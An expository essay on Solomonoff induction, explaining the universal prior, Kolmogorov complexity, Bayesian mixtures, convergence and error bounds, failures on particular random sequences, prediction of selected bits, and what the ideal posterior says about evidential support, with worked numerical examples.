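# Solomonoff induction and the limits of idealised inference for bounded agents

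## Predicting a sequence from everything observed so far

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of learning from experience that the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in the 1960s. It describes a predictor that receives a sequence of observations, treats every process a computer program could carry out as a possible source of them, and predicts the next observation by weighing all these possibilities together. Short programs start with more weight than long ones, and the observations then shift the weights. No computer can carry out this calculation exactly, but the ideal predictor is useful as a benchmark because it defines how strongly a body of observations supports one explanation over another. A bounded agent, meaning a person or machine with limited time or memory, can fall short of this benchmark in ways that the theory of computation makes precise.

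### The prediction task

Observations arrive one bit at a time. After t bits, the predictor has the full string x of zeros and ones observed so far and gives a probability that the next bit will be 1. That bit then arrives and is added to the string, and the process repeats. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) defines a predictor as a function that takes each finite string of bits to a probability distribution over the two possible next bits.

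Many problems can be framed as sequence prediction. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that predicting tomorrow's weather, the stock market or the colour of the next raven means continuing a history, and that classification and regression problems fit the same form. The predictor needs only good probabilities for the next bit, so it doesn't have to settle on one true account of its observations.

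A hypothesis, in this setting, assigns a probability to every finite string. Write μ(x) for the probability that the sequence begins with x if hypothesis μ is true. The empty string has probability 1, because every sequence begins with it, and the probability of x must equal the sum of the probabilities of its two one-bit extensions:

μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x)

A function that meets both conditions is a probability measure. The fair-coin hypothesis gives each string of length t the probability 2^(−t). A deterministic hypothesis, such as that a deck of cards is in a known order, gives probability 1 to the one string it predicts at each length and 0 to all others. Under a hypothesis μ, the probability of a 1 after the history x is μ(x1)/μ(x).

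### Bayes' rule

A predictor with several hypotheses needs a way to combine them. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of a hypothesis before the observations (the prior) by the probability that the hypothesis gives to the observations (the likelihood), then divides by the sum of these products over all the hypotheses. The result is the probability of the hypothesis after the observations (the posterior).

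Suppose a device prints bits, and the predictor considers only two hypotheses: the device always prints 1, or it prints the results of fair coin tosses. The predictor starts with probability 0.1 for "always 1" and 0.9 for the coin. The device prints 1111. "Always 1" gives that string probability 1 and the coin gives it 1/16. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities gives 0.1 and 0.05625, which add up to 0.15625. Dividing each product by this total gives posterior probabilities of 0.64 for "always 1" and 0.36 for the coin. The predictor then averages the two hypotheses' predictions for the fifth bit, weighted by these posteriors, so the probability of another 1 is 0.64 × 1 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.82.

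A shorter calculation gives the same number. The Bayesian mixture ξ(x) is the average of the probability of x under each hypothesis, weighted by the hypotheses' priors. Here ξ(1111) is 0.15625 and ξ(11111) is 0.128125, and dividing the second by the first again gives 0.82. Dividing two values of the mixture always gives the same result as computing the posteriors separately, so a single function can later replace an infinite collection of hypotheses.

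Bayes' rule does not determine the prior, and a different starting weight for "always 1" would have produced a different prediction. Sterkenburg describes what he calls the Bayesian establishment view, on which rationality requires a person's probabilities to be consistent with one another and to change by Bayes' rule, but does not determine the starting probabilities. On that view there is no universal prior, whereas Solomonoff's theory proposes one.

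### Log loss

Log loss is a score for comparing predictors. It is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that actually came, and it measures surprise in bits. A prediction of 1/2 has a loss of one bit whichever bit comes. The loss is two bits if the predictor gave the actual bit a probability of 1/4, zero if it was certain and right, and infinite if it was certain and wrong. In the example, the prediction of 0.82 has a loss of about 0.29 bits if the device prints another 1 and about 2.47 bits if it prints 0.

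A predictor's losses on the successive bits of a string x add up to −log₂ of the probability it gives x, because its next-bit probabilities multiply to give that probability. On 1111 the fair-coin hypothesis loses 4 bits, "always 1" loses none, and the mixture loses about 2.68. However long the run of 1s continues, the mixture's total loss never exceeds that of "always 1" by more than about 3.32 bits, because the mixture always gives the string at least 0.1 times the probability that "always 1" gives it, and −log₂ 0.1 is about 3.32. Sterkenburg proves the general result that, on every string, a mixture's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in it by at most −log₂ of that hypothesis's prior weight.

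### Programs, universal machines and Kolmogorov complexity

Solomonoff used programs as the hypotheses. The standard model of a computer is the Turing machine, an abstract device with a finite table of instructions and unlimited memory. Because any such table can be encoded as a string of bits, one can list all Turing machines and build a universal machine, which reads the code for any other machine and behaves as that machine would. An everyday computer would be a universal machine if it had unlimited memory.

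Prediction requires a type of Turing machine called a monotone machine. It reads its input bits and writes its output bits in order, and it cannot erase what it has written. Its output therefore grows only at the end, as an observation history does, and may continue forever.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a given universal machine. (For a monotone machine, "produces" means that the output begins with the string.) A million bits of alternating 0 and 1 have low complexity, because a short program with a loop prints them. The first million binary digits of π also have low complexity, although they look irregular. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because few strings can be compressed much. Fewer than 2^(n−k) programs are shorter than n − k bits, and each produces at most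 one string of n bits, so fewer than one n-bit string in 2^k can be compressed by more than k bits. For k = 20, that is fewer than one in a million. The complexity depends on the choice of universal machine, but changing the machine changes it by at most a constant.

### The universal prior

Now feed a universal monotone machine with the results of fair coin tosses. The universal prior of x, written M(x), is the probability that the output begins with x. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, give it as a sum:

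M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

Here |p| is the length of p in bits, and 2^(−|p|) is the chance that the coin tosses produce p. A program is minimal for x if it makes the machine write x and no shorter initial part of it does. Without that condition, the sum would count the same coin tosses many times, because bits added after a program that already writes x don't change x. The ideal predictor conditions this prior on the full observation history, with no limit on computation. It assigns probability M(x1)/M(x) to the next bit being 1.

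A toy machine makes the arithmetic visible. It is not universal, since it understands only four commands.

| Input begins with | Output | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000… for ever | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0101… for ever | 1/4 |
| 110 | 01, then nothing more | 1/8 |
| 111 | a copy of every later input bit | 1/8 |

Suppose the history is 01. The command 10 contributes 1/4, and the command 110 contributes 1/8. The copying command contributes 1/32 because its input must be 11101, which is five bits long, so M(01) is 13/32. For the extension 010, the alternating command still contributes 1/4 and the copying command now contributes 1/64, for a total of 17/64. For 011, only the copying command contributes, adding 1/64. The predictor therefore gives 0 a probability of 17/26, about 0.65, and 1 a probability of 1/26, about 0.04.

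These two figures do not add up to one. The missing 8/26 belongs to the command 110, which accounts for the history perfectly and then writes nothing more. A universal machine has many programs of this sort, so in general

M(x0) + M(x1) ≤ M(x)

and the value for the empty string is at most 1. A function that satisfies these weaker conditions is a semimeasure. One cannot repair M by striking out the programs that stop producing output, because no general procedure identifies them all.

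Solomonoff disliked this feature. Gács and Vitányi report that he went on advocating a rescaled version, in which the two probabilities add up to one, through a long technical argument with the mathematicians Leonid Levin and Robert Solovay. In the toy case, rescaling gives 17/18 and 1/18. A program can approximate M by guesses that only ever rise towards the true value, but the rescaled version loses this property. The missing probability is also limited. Solomonoff's *Abstracts of Selected Publications* states a 2008 result that the probabilities that no next bit appears, summed over the whole sequence, have an expected total of at most k ln 2, where k is the Kolmogorov complexity of the distribution that generates the data. Some writers interpret the missing probability as the chance that the world ends. Sterkenburg objects that if any learning problem can be encoded as a binary sequence,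 that possibility could be encoded in the bits too. He regards semimeasures mainly as a formal necessity, which seems right, because they enter the theory through the behaviour of machines and not through any thought about what observers might see.

The toy machine also shows a second way to write M. On random input, the copying command is just the fair-coin hypothesis, with weight 1/8. The whole prior is then half of "all zeros", a quarter of "alternating", an eighth of "01 and stop" and an eighth of "fair coin": a Bayesian mixture of four hypotheses. The same regrouping works for a universal machine. The first coin tosses happen to spell out the code for some machine i, and the remaining tosses serve as that machine's random input. This gives

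M(x) = Σ w(i) ν_i(x)

where ν_i(x) is the probability that machine i writes x on random input and w(i) is 2 to the power of minus the length of its code. The hypotheses ν_i are exactly the semimeasures that a program can approximate from below, and they include every computable probability measure. Sterkenburg states the equivalence in both directions: each universal prior is such a mixture with computable weights, and each such mixture is the universal prior of some machine. A reader may therefore picture deterministic programs fed with coin tosses or probabilistic hypotheses with prior weights, as convenient.

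No term in the mixture is negative, so M(x) is at least w(i)ν_i(x) for every hypothesis ν_i and every string x. This property, called dominance, extends the guarantee from the two-hypothesis example to the full mixture. The ideal predictor's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis by at most the length of that hypothesis's code in bits.

### Occam's razor and the rule of keeping every consistent hypothesis

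The universal prior draws on two old principles that conflict. Rathmanner and Hutter trace one to Epicurus, who held around 300 BC that one should never discard a theory consistent with the observations. The other is Occam's razor, which in its strong form keeps only the simplest consistent theory. The prior keeps every program whose output begins with the observed history, however long the program is, but each extra bit of length halves the program's weight. Gács and Vitányi also find in it Laplace's rule of treating alternatives equally when nothing favours one of them, because programs of the same length get the same weight.

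In practice the short programs count for most. If Km(x) is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x, then Gács and Vitányi give the bounds

Km(x) − 2 log Km(x) ≤ −log M(x) ≤ Km(x)

The right-hand inequality holds because the shortest program is one term of the sum. By the left-hand inequality, all the other programs together can raise the probability only by a limited amount. Predicting from the shortest program and predicting from all programs therefore assign a similar total surprise to a history.

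This does not necessarily vindicate Occam's razor. Sterkenburg points out that one can define the same class of priors by feeding the machine random input from a source other than a fair coin, and the simple link between weight and program length then disappears. The predictor provably succeeds because of dominance, which requires only that every hypothesis has some positive weight. Weights spread over infinitely many hypotheses must shrink towards zero if their sum is to stay finite, so some preference among hypotheses is unavoidable. But Sterkenburg's point has force, because the proof does not require the preferred hypotheses to be simple in any ordinary sense.

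### Origins

Solomonoff studied physics at the University of Chicago, where he exchanged ideas with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to base probability on logic. In 1956 he attended the summer conference at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. Gács and Vitányi recount a conversation there with John McCarthy, one of the organisers. McCarthy proposed that every mathematical problem amounts to finding an input that makes a given machine produce a desired output. Solomonoff offered the continuation of a sequence as a counterexample. McCarthy suggested that if a machine had produced the sequence so far, its further output might count as a reasonable continuation, but the group took the idea no further in that conversation.

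Solomonoff returned to the problem in a technical report of 1960 and a two-part journal paper of 1964. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) presented four models of induction, one of them a Bayesian model with priors set by the lengths of inputs to a universal machine. Solomonoff conceded that the paper contained few rigorous results. One difficulty was that the weights could sum to infinity. There are 2^n strings of length n, so giving each a weight of 2^(−n) makes the total 1 for every length and infinite over all lengths. Solomonoff used ad hoc corrections. Levin, a student of the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, removed the problem around 1970 with the monotone-machine definition now in use, and proved dominance.

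Kolmogorov reached the idea of complexity independently in 1963 and 1964, out of an interest in information and randomness, and began to credit Solomonoff in print in 1968. Gregory Chaitin arrived at it separately in the same decade. The name "Kolmogorov complexity" stuck even though Solomonoff was first. Vitányi remarks in *A General System for Machine Learning* that for Solomonoff the notion was a side product of his work on induction.

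### What the theory idealises

The ideal predictor needs unlimited computation, because finding M(x) exactly requires knowing the output of infinitely many programs, including programs that run forever without writing another bit. It also needs perfect memory, because the formula uses the whole string x, and a bit from the distant past can matter as much as the latest one if some program connects it to what comes next. A person who keeps only a summary of past experience therefore departs from the ideal, even if the summary is good.

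The third idealisation is that the hypotheses include every computable process. Most statistical methods begin with a limited family of models and can fail when the truth lies outside it. The mixture in M gives every computable source positive weight. This class is very wide, but restricting the hypotheses to it is still an assumption about the world. Sterkenburg notes that calling the class universal would require holding that nature produces only computable sequences, which is hard to evaluate. He cites the statistician Schervish's quip that the limits of computation bind statisticians but, as far as he knows, not nature. The assumption does allow for chance, since a computable hypothesis may be probabilistic. For example, a fair coin produces sequences that no program could predict bit by bit, but a very short program can compute the coin's probabilities.

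## How conditioning on the history narrows the hypotheses

The ideal predictor starts with every computable process as a candidate. It then uses the observation history to shift the weights among them, applying the same calculation to each new bit.

### One update

When a bit arrives, the predictor multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that bit. It then rescales all the weights so that they add up to one. If w_t(i) is the weight of hypothesis ν_i after t bits, the rule is

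w_(t+1)(i) = w_t(i) × ν_i(new bit | history) / Z

where Z is the sum of all the products. Z is also the probability that the mixture as a whole gave to the bit, so a hypothesis gains weight exactly when it gave the bit a higher probability than the mixture did. Sterkenburg presents the same rule as a way of pooling predictors, in which each predictor's influence on the joint prediction rises and falls with its record.

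A deterministic program gives each bit a probability of either 1 or 0. Its weight is multiplied by that probability, so the weight stays the same while the program's output matches the history and becomes zero permanently at the first error. If a program stops writing, its weight also becomes zero when the next bit arrives. If a probabilistic hypothesis always gives both possible bits a nonzero probability, a surprising bit reduces its weight but never to zero.

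Suppose the predictor considers only three hypotheses, with stipulated starting weights. "Alternate" prints 0101… forever and has weight 2^(−10). "Fair coin" has weight 2^(−5). "Switch" matches "Alternate" through bit 999 and prints the opposite bits from bit 1,000 on. Its weight is 2^(−30) because its program needs extra length to specify the change. The observed history is 0101…, and the table gives the weights before rescaling.

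| Bits observed | Alternate | Fair coin | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2^(−10) | 2^(−5) | 2^(−30) |
| 5 | 2^(−10) | 2^(−10) | 2^(−30) |
| 20 | 2^(−10) | 2^(−25) | 2^(−30) |
| 25 | 2^(−10) | 2^(−30) | 2^(−30) |
| 999 | 2^(−10) | 2^(−1004) | 2^(−30) |

The coin starts with a lead of 32 to 1 over "alternate" but loses half its weight with every bit, so the two are level after five bits. After 20 bits "alternate" leads the coin by 2^15, or 32,768 to 1, and holds about 99.997 percent of the total weight. Its lead over "switch" is still 2^20, about a million to one, because both programs have predicted every bit correctly. That lead comes entirely from the prior. Whether the weight of a surviving hypothesis measures how well the evidence supports it is a separate question.

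Either value of bit 1,000 rules out one of the two deterministic programs. If the bit is 1, "switch" drops out. If it is 0, "alternate" drops out even though it held nearly all the weight, and "switch" then has 2^975 times the weight of the coin. The predictor adjusts within one bit because it never discarded the unlikely program.

### Evidence that accumulates slowly

"Alternate" gained a full bit on the coin with every observation. Two probabilistic hypotheses usually separate much more slowly. Let the true source be a coin that lands 1 with probability 0.6, and let its rival be the fair coin. Each 1 multiplies the true hypothesis's weight, relative to the rival's, by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, which is a gain of 0.263 bits. Each 0 multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, a loss of 0.322 bits. The average gain is

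0.6 × 0.263 − 0.4 × 0.322 ≈ 0.029 bits per toss

At that rate, the true hypothesis needs about 690 tosses to gain the 20 bits that "alternate" gained in 20 observations. Chance can also put the fair coin ahead for a while. The expected gain after 100 tosses is 2.9 bits, but in about 18 percent of such runs 55 or fewer 1s come up, and the fair coin then fits the record better.

For small biases, the rate is roughly proportional to the square of the bias. A coin that lands 1 with probability 0.51 yields only about 0.0003 bits per toss, so a 20-bit gain takes roughly 69,000 tosses, even for a predictor with no limit on computing time.

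### From dominance to a limit on total error

These examples involve two or three hypotheses, but the universal prior includes infinitely many. A short argument is still enough to bound the ideal predictor's loss as it narrows them down.

Suppose that a computable probability measure μ generates the observations, and write K(μ) for the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. The weight of μ in the mixture is about 2^(−K(μ)), so by dominance, for every string x

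M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x)

Strictly, the right-hand side also needs a constant factor that depends on the universal machine. This factor adds a fixed number of bits to K(μ) in the bounds that follow.

On every string, the ideal predictor's total log loss is therefore at most K(μ) bits more than that of a forecaster who knew μ from the start.

The remaining step averages over histories. The extra loss, log₂ of μ(x)/M(x), splits into one term for each bit, because μ(x) and M(x) are both products of next-bit probabilities. Given the history before bit t, the expected value of the term for that bit is

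D_t = Σ μ(b | history) log₂ [μ(b | history) / M(b | history)], over b = 0 and b = 1

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions. It is zero when they agree and positive when they differ. Averaging the log-loss bound over the histories that μ generates therefore gives

E[D_1] + E[D_2] + E[D_3] + … ≤ K(μ)

where E stands for the expected value. The number of observations does not appear on the right-hand side, so K(μ) bits is a total for an endless sequence. If the shortest program for μ has 100 bits, the predictor can expect to pay at most 100 bits for not having known μ, however long it goes on predicting.

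The loss can be uneven. In the example with three hypotheses, suppose "switch" is the true source. The predictor loses about 5 bits at the start, while the coin still has most of the weight. It then loses almost nothing over more than 900 bits of the sequence, and 20 bits at once when bit 1,000 arrives.

### How many mistakes the bound allows

A standard inequality, due to Pinsker, says that the squared difference between two predicted probabilities of a 0 is at most (ln 2)/2 times their divergence in bits. Adding up over all positions gives the theorem that Solomonoff proved in 1978. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, states it in this form:

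Σ_t E[(M(0 | history) − μ(0 | history))²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K(μ) + constant

An infinite sum of squares can be finite only if the terms tend to zero, so the ideal predictor's probabilities converge to the true ones with μ-probability 1.

The sum also limits how often the predictor is far off. If K(μ) is 100 and the constant is negligible, the sum is at most 34.7. Each error larger than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such errors is below about 3,470 over the entire future. The bound doesn't determine when they happen. If the errors shrank steadily, they would have to fall faster than 1/√t, but large errors may also occur after a long run of small ones, as in the switching example. For this reason, Hutter rejects a standard textbook's claim that the expected squared error falls faster than 1/t.

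A bound on the expected error still allows the total error to be very large on occasion. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, show that this is very improbable. They measure the error of each prediction by the Hellinger distance, which is the sum, over the possible bits, of the squared difference between the square roots of the predicted and true probabilities. The expected total of these distances is at most K(μ) ln 2, and the probability that the total exceeds this bound by c or more is at most e^(−c/2). For a source with K(μ) = 100 bits, the expected total is at most 69.3, and the probability that the total exceeds 89.3 is below one in 20,000.

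The ideal predictor makes only finitely many wrong guesses when the source is deterministic and computable. Suppose that a program p of |p| bits computes the sequence, and that the predictor always guesses the bit it considers more probable. Dominance limits its total log loss to |p| bits. When a guess is wrong, the predictor has given the actual bit a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least one bit to the log loss. It can therefore make at most |p| wrong guesses. For example, if a 500-bit program computes the binary digits of π, the predictor makes at most 500 wrong guesses in the whole infinite expansion.

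With a random source, even a forecaster who knows μ keeps making mistakes, so the useful measure of the ideal predictor is how many more it makes. Let E_n be the informed forecaster's expected number of mistakes in the first n bits. The ideal predictor's expected excess over E_n is at most 2K(μ) ln 2 + √(8 K(μ) E_n ln 2), which grows more slowly than E_n. The square root comes from sources whose probabilities lie close to 1/2, where a small error in a probability can reverse the guess. If the true probability of a 1 always stays at least 0.1 away from 1/2, the expected excess over the whole sequence is at most 10 K(μ) ln 2, which is about 690 mistakes when K(μ) is 100 bits.

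### Merging of opinions

Solomonoff's theorem concerns predictions of the next bit, while a theorem that the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 covers the entire future. Suppose one forecaster uses the true measure μ and another uses a measure ξ that gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under μ. Then, with μ-probability 1, their opinions merge as the history grows, which means that the largest difference between the probabilities they give any future event shrinks to zero. A Bayesian mixture meets the condition for each of its hypotheses, because it gives every event at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. Sterkenburg uses this theorem to prove that a mixture's predictions converge whenever one of its hypotheses is true.

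These events can involve infinitely many bits. If the true source prints only zeros, the ideal predictor's probability that no 1 will ever appear tends to one as the number of observed zeros grows, although that number is always finite. The theory thus accounts for growing confidence in an unrestricted generalisation.

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it does not bound the total error as Solomonoff's does. It also guarantees agreement only when its condition holds. If a coin's bias is a number that no program can compute, no computable hypothesis matches the coin exactly, and dominance no longer guarantees agreement about the infinite future. The predictions for the next toss still become accurate on average, because the mixture contains coins with rational biases arbitrarily close to the true one.

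### Hypotheses that the data never separate

Conditioning changes the ratio between two hypotheses' weights only when they assign different probabilities to an observed bit. Three kinds of difference between hypotheses therefore remain however much data arrives.

Two programs may compute the same thing, as when one prints 01 in a loop and the other counts upwards from zero and prints each number's remainder after division by two. Conditioning on the history leaves their weights in the ratio that the prior gave them. Such duplicates are common in the universal mixture because Levin's effective list of all hypotheses contains repetitions. They don't harm prediction, since only their combined weight matters.

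For every number n, there is a program that follows the present pattern until bit n and then departs from it, and no finite history rules out all of these programs. Hutter and Muchnik show that after n − 1 zeros, the ideal predictor's probability that bit n will be a 1 is 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints n. A typical number with a thousand binary digits needs a program of about a thousand bits, but 2^1000 needs a far shorter one, so the predictor assigns a much higher probability to a change at bit 2^1000 than at a typical position of similar size. The probability of a change falls overall as the history grows, but it rises again at positions that are easy to describe.

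This residual doubt can distort the probabilities of rare events. Hutter and Muchnik consider a source in which bit n is a 1 with probability 1/(2n³), whatever came before. Such a source has a 45 percent chance of printing only zeros. If it does, the predictor overestimates the probability of a 1 by a factor that grows at least in proportion to n. The predicted and true probabilities both tend to zero, so their difference does too, as the theorem requires. Their ratio is certain to tend to one only for the bits that actually occur.

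Causal hypotheses are a third case. Suppose a history records every hour whether a lamp is on and whether a fan is on. Each is on half the time, and their states match in 90 percent of the hours. One hypothesis is that the lamp's circuit drives the fan, and another is that the fan's circuit drives the lamp. Both assign probability 0.45 to "both on", 0.45 to "both off" and 0.05 to each mismatch. Every hour therefore multiplies their weights by the same factor, and a longer history of this kind would not favour either one. If somebody set the lamp by hand and the history recorded it, the hypotheses would assign different probabilities to the fan's response, so the history could distinguish them.

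### Accurate prediction without identification

The ideal predictor can become as accurate as a forecaster who knows the truth without ever settling on the true hypothesis. Suppose the source is a fair coin, and a rival hypothesis says the first toss had a 0.6 chance of landing 1 and all later tosses are fair. The first toss multiplies the rival's weight relative to the true hypothesis by 1.2 if it lands 1, or by 0.8 if it lands 0. Both hypotheses make the same predictions from the second toss onwards, so later tosses never change this ratio and the predictor never learns which hypothesis is true.

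The minimum description length principle selects the single hypothesis with the smallest sum of its own length and its log loss on the history. Its predictions converge when the true hypothesis is in the class, but the selected hypothesis can change infinitely often. A forecaster can also guess as well as possible while believing the wrong probabilities. If a coin lands 1 with probability 1/3, a forecaster who believes the probability is 1/4 will guess 0 every time. A forecaster who knows the true probability will do the same, so their error counts will always be equal.

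Rathmanner and Hutter argue that identification is unnecessary because the observed data are already in the past, and only what an observer can infer about future observations affects a decision. People find models satisfying, and scientists build them, but later work often overturns them, and only the predictions matter in practice. This argument is convincing for an observer whose choices don't affect the source. It is less convincing for a person about to set the lamp by hand for the first time, because the two causal hypotheses predict different responses from the fan, and the history gives no evidence for one over the other. Rathmanner and Hutter could correctly answer that the fan's response is itself a future observation, but the prediction for it will depend on the prior until somebody tries the experiment.

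### Random sequences on which convergence fails

Solomonoff's theorem holds with probability 1, which permits exceptions as long as their total probability is zero. Mathematicians asked whether the exceptions might all be sequences that no one would call random in the first place. The usual definition of randomness for an individual sequence comes from Per Martin-Löf, and Levin showed that it can be stated with the universal prior itself. A sequence is random with respect to μ if some constant c satisfies

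M(x) ≤ c μ(x)

for every initial part x of the sequence. On such a sequence no computable rival ever gains more than a fixed factor over μ. The sequence also passes every effective statistical test, such as the test that the frequency of 1s approaches the right value. Nearly all sequences that μ generates are random in this sense, in that together they have probability 1.

Hutter found that two published proofs of convergence on all random sequences were incomplete. He also used small mixtures of coins to show that dominance alone is not enough to prove convergence. Suppose a mixture contains only coins with biases 1/4 and 1/2. The bits can be arranged so that about 37 percent are 1s and neither coin ever assigns them a much higher probability than the other does. Judged by this mixture, the sequence is random with respect to both coins, yet the predictions cannot converge to both 1/4 and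 1/2. If the mixture contained coins of every rational bias, one with a bias near 0.37 would eventually assign the bits a much higher probability than either of these coins, and the sequence would count as random for neither. Whether convergence holds therefore depends on what else the mixture contains.

Hutter and Muchnik later partly answered the question for the universal prior. They took a particular random sequence for the fair coin and built a semimeasure that behaves badly on it. If a given universal prior's predictions converge on that sequence, averaging the prior with this semimeasure gives a new prior whose predictions keep missing the true probability at a non-vanishing share of positions. The new prior is still universal because it retains at least half of every dominance constant. At least some universal priors therefore fail on some random sequences. They left open whether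 all universal priors do. They also constructed a narrower mixture, restricted to hypotheses that are measures or nearly so, whose predictions converge on every random sequence, but this mixture no longer dominates every semimeasure that a program can approximate from below.

Both this failure and a later one that Lattimore and Hutter established concern the fair coin. In *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, a University of Amsterdam master's thesis, Saarinen (2025) extends them to other computable measures that satisfy a boundedness condition, and calls the extension a further blow to the idea of Solomonoff induction as a gold standard for learning. This overstates the damage if the concern is expected performance, because the failing sequences still have total probability zero and every bound derived above still holds. However, the results do show that the ideal predictor can fail on individual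 sequences that look random by every effective test.

The choice of universal machine matters here too. Sterkenburg notes that for any two universal predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions do not converge to each other. A universal predictor is therefore not guaranteed to converge on a sequence whenever some predictor in its pool does, so Sterkenburg defines its optimality by total log loss.

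### Patterns confined to selected bits

The theorems so far assume that a computable process generates the entire sequence, but many learnable patterns occur in sequences that do not meet this assumption. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, consider a sequence in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. The even bits are easy to predict, but if the odd bits come from no computable source, Solomonoff's theorem gives no guarantee about any of the bits.

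The same structure appears in online classification, where a learner sees an image of a character, predicts its label, sees the true label, then moves on to the next image. The rule that connects images to labels may be short even if no simple process generates the images.

Lattimore and colleagues proved that whether M learns a pattern covering only some bits of a sequence depends on how one treats the missing probability, the part of M that belongs to programs which stop producing output. One option is to rescale M so that its two next-bit probabilities add up to one. If a computable rule then correctly predicts infinitely many bits of a sequence and makes no prediction for the others, the rescaled probability of the correct bit tends to one at the positions the rule predicts. Without rescaling, this can fail even when each even bit repeats the bit before it. On one specially constructed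 sequence, programs that stop keep receiving so much weight that the probability of the correct even bit does not converge to one, though it stays above some positive constant. Rescaling leaves the ratio between the two bits' probabilities unchanged, so both versions favour the same bit, and the failure affects only the stated probability.

The proof bounds the total weight of the programs that continue the history with the wrong bit. Because the rule is computable, we can detect the first place where a program's output violates it and cut the output off there. Each of these programs then prints one finite string, and the total weight of such programs becomes negligible compared with M as the history grows. The rule must give an answer, or explicitly abstain, on every history that actually occurs. If it could abstain by running forever, we could not tell whether a program had violated it,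 and Lattimore and colleagues suspected that the theorem would then be false.

They left the speed of convergence open and hoped for a bound like the one for computable sequences, where the summed errors are at most proportional to the length of the rule. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, show that no such bound exists. They also note that the 2011 proof relied on a result from a private communication, of which they could find no public version. Their own theorem proves convergence without that result for rules that give an answer or abstain on every possible history. It bounds the sum of the squared errors, so the errors must converge to zero.

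Their method is a game between two players, Alice and Bob, who each spread at most one unit of probability over the possible strings. Alice puts hers on continuations that violate the pattern, and Bob tries to keep his probability large wherever she does. A computable winning strategy for Bob is a hypothesis in the universal mixture, and its weight there limits the predictor's errors. A winning strategy for Alice shows how large the errors can become.

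The table compares the resulting bounds on summed squared errors with Solomonoff's, where k is the length in bits of the program for whatever is computable. The first row omits additive constants, and the others omit constant factors.

| What a k-bit program computes | Bound on the summed squared errors |
|---|---|
| The probabilities of the whole sequence | 0.35 k (expected value) |
| A pattern in some of the bits | k⁴ × 4^k |
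| A classifier that runs within a fixed time limit | k³ (log k)⁴ |

For a 20-bit program, the bound in the first row is about 7 and the bound in the second is more than 10^17. Convergence on an arbitrary pattern is certain in the limit, but the known bound gives no guarantee within any realistic number of observations. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a polynomial bound also holds in the second row. The bound in the third row is much more favourable, which matters for cases like their example of a classifier that separates black-and-white films from colour films. The classifier is simple, but any realistic probability distribution over films is very complex, and Solomonoff's bound would include the complexity of both.

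The sum of the unsquared errors, by contrast, can grow without limit for some choices of inputs, even when the correct label is always 0. The growth over N labels is at least of the order of log N/(log log N)². With base-2 logarithms, this expression is only about 1 at a million labels. Ordinary conditional probability in the universal mixture treats both inputs and labels as data to predict. Bauwens and Kuznetsov discuss an alternative definition, online algorithmic probability, which keeps the summed errors for the constant classifier below a fixed bound however many labels arrive.

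## What the ideal posterior says about evidential support

After 999 alternating bits, "alternate" had about a million times the weight of "switch", although both had predicted every bit correctly. A posterior depends on the starting weights as well as the observations, so measuring how strongly a history supports a hypothesis requires separating the two.

### Likelihood ratios and posteriors

The likelihood ratio is the probability that one hypothesis gives the observations divided by the probability that another gives them. Its base-2 logarithm is the evidence in bits. For two hypotheses, Bayes' rule takes the form

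posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In the example, 20 alternating bits give "alternate" 20 bits of evidence over the fair coin but none over "switch".

People who agree on what two hypotheses predict will agree on the likelihood ratio, whatever their priors. But this ratio alone is a poor guide to what to believe. Suppose 100 coin tosses produce an irregular string, and somebody then proposes a program that contains the string and prints it. The string has probability 1 under the program and 2^(−100) under a fair coin, so the evidence favours the program by 100 bits. The universal prior cancels this advantage, because the program is about 100 bits longer than the one for a fair coin.

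Rathmanner and Hutter use Solomonoff induction to answer the problem of old evidence, which asks whether data can support a hypothesis that someone devised to fit them. The ideal predictor's class already contains every computable hypothesis, so a newly proposed one gets a prior weight determined by its length. The old data then count for or against it just as they would if someone had proposed it before seeing them.

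Many hypotheses of interest are collections of programs. "All ravens are black" covers every program that never prints a non-black raven, and these programs differ in how often they print ravens. The probability of the data under such a hypothesis is an average over its programs, weighted by their priors. So even the likelihood ratio depends on the prior when the hypotheses are collections.

### Total evidence

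Carnap required anyone who applies inductive logic to use all the evidence available. A calculation from selected facts can be correct and still mislead, because the omitted facts might reverse the result. The ideal predictor meets this requirement of total evidence by conditioning on the full observation history.

Suppose the history is 0101… for 100 bits, and an observer keeps only the number of 1s, which is 50. The fair coin gives that count a probability of about 0.08, and "alternate" gives it probability 1, so the count provides about 3.7 bits of evidence for "alternate" over the fair coin. The full history provides 100 bits of evidence. The hypothesis that the source prints fifty 0s and then fifty 1s also gives the count probability 1, so the count cannot distinguish it from "alternate", although the second bit of the history rules out this hypothesis.

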